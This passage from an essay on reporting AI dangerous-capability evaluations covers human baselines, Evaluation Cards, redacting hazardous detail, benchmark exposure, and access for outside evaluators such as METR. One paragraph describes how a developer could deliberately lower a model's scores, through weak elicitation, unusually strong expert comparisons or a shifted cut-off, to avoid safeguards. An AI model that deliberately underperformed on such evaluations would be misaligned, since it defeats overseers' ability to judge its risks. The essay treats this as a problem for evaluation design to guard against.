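Full results can also make a model look less alarming. Without task B, most of the model's successes would come from task A, and the registered rule would require more testing instead of safeguards. The model would still be at 280% of the average novice's level, which sounds like a clear danger when reported without the full results.

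The longer report also has weaknesses. Someone still has to judge whether task B resembles a serious attack, and the cut-off of 10 successes is partly arbitrary. The company also tested the model alone, so it assumed that a novice could use the result, which a controlled study could check. Readers can raise these objections because the report includes details that the two-sentence version mostly leaves out.

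The human data would cost a manageable $60,000. At $200 an hour, the basic rate in one of STREAM's examples, 12 experts working for 20 hours each would cost $48,000. The novices would cost another $12,000 at $30 an hour. The company could reuse the human scores for later models if the tasks and conditions stayed the same. A rule-out claim would require more computing, since eight tasks with 300 attempts each make 2,400 runs.

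### Readability, hazardous detail and gaming

The longer report opens with the decision because a busy official may not read past the first sentence. The details then have to be easy to find.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an online system with this aim. The system combines information about models, tests and individual results, and offers separate views for researchers and policy readers. Readers can trace each score through up to five levels, from a family of related tests down to the scoring rule. For example, they can trace a claim that GPT-5 gets 0.994 on "MATH" to its accuracy on the advanced questions in one version of that test.

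Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 published results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule, they could not find all the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported results. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half of cases.

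Evaluation Cards would not satisfy the whole list, however. Reuel and colleagues collect what developers have already published and leave commitments made before a test to separate registration systems. A developer could therefore choose its threshold after seeing the score, and a complete card might not show this.

McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold details that would help an attacker without losing marks, provided they show them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, which then confirms the relevant facts in the report. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that even people in intelligence and healthcare can usually share their general methods while protecting sensitive data and results. The table for Model M does not identify the ten tasks but gives every count behind the decision.

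Publishing the questions has another cost, because developers can train on them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express how well a question separates strong models from weaker ones like this:

**Discriminating power = φ(difficulty − model ability) × (1 − exposure)**

The function φ is highest when a question's difficulty matches the ability of the best models. Exposure runs from 0 for a question nobody has seen to 1 for one that developers or their models can fully predict. A question loses half its value at an exposure of 0.5 and all of it at 1.

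Esposito and Zhang recommend protecting the questions and publishing the procedures. They also argue that replacing spoiled questions becomes more expensive as models improve, because fewer people can write questions that are hard enough. Their labor data come from a single commercial platform, so the theory is better developed than the evidence for it. None of the eight items on the list requires a developer to publish its questions. A single redacted example, which Reed and colleagues recommend, would show readers roughly how hard the questions are, at little risk.

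Developers who game a benchmark usually want to raise their scores, but a developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards has a reason to lower them. It could put little effort into elicitation, compare the model with unusually strong experts or move the cut-off after seeing the results. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent any of this. Registering the rule before the test and keeping full elicitation records make it harder, especially if someone outside the company can inspect them.

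### Outside evaluators

An outside check is limited by what the evaluator can see and publish. METR is open about both limits in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR lists the non-public evidence it used, including five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also tries to mark the conclusions that depend on this evidence, so readers know which ones they can't check.

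In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

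These arrangements are a clear improvement on a summary that nobody outside the company can check. But an evaluator inside the company still has to publish what it tested, how hard it tried and what it found. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the US research institute Brookings, drew this distinction between access and evidence in September, before either announcement. The agreed scope also matters, because an assessor who looks at only one kind of risk can't vouch for the rest.

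Even a narrow redaction can change the conclusion. Readers would lose little if the company behind Model M removed the description of task B, but without that task's row in the table, the remaining nine tasks would no longer cross the threshold. Evaluators should therefore be free to publish whether redacted material would change the decision, even when they can't publish the material. A delay past the model's release can do similar damage. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how long their safety teams had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. Outside evaluators could publish the same facts about their own work.
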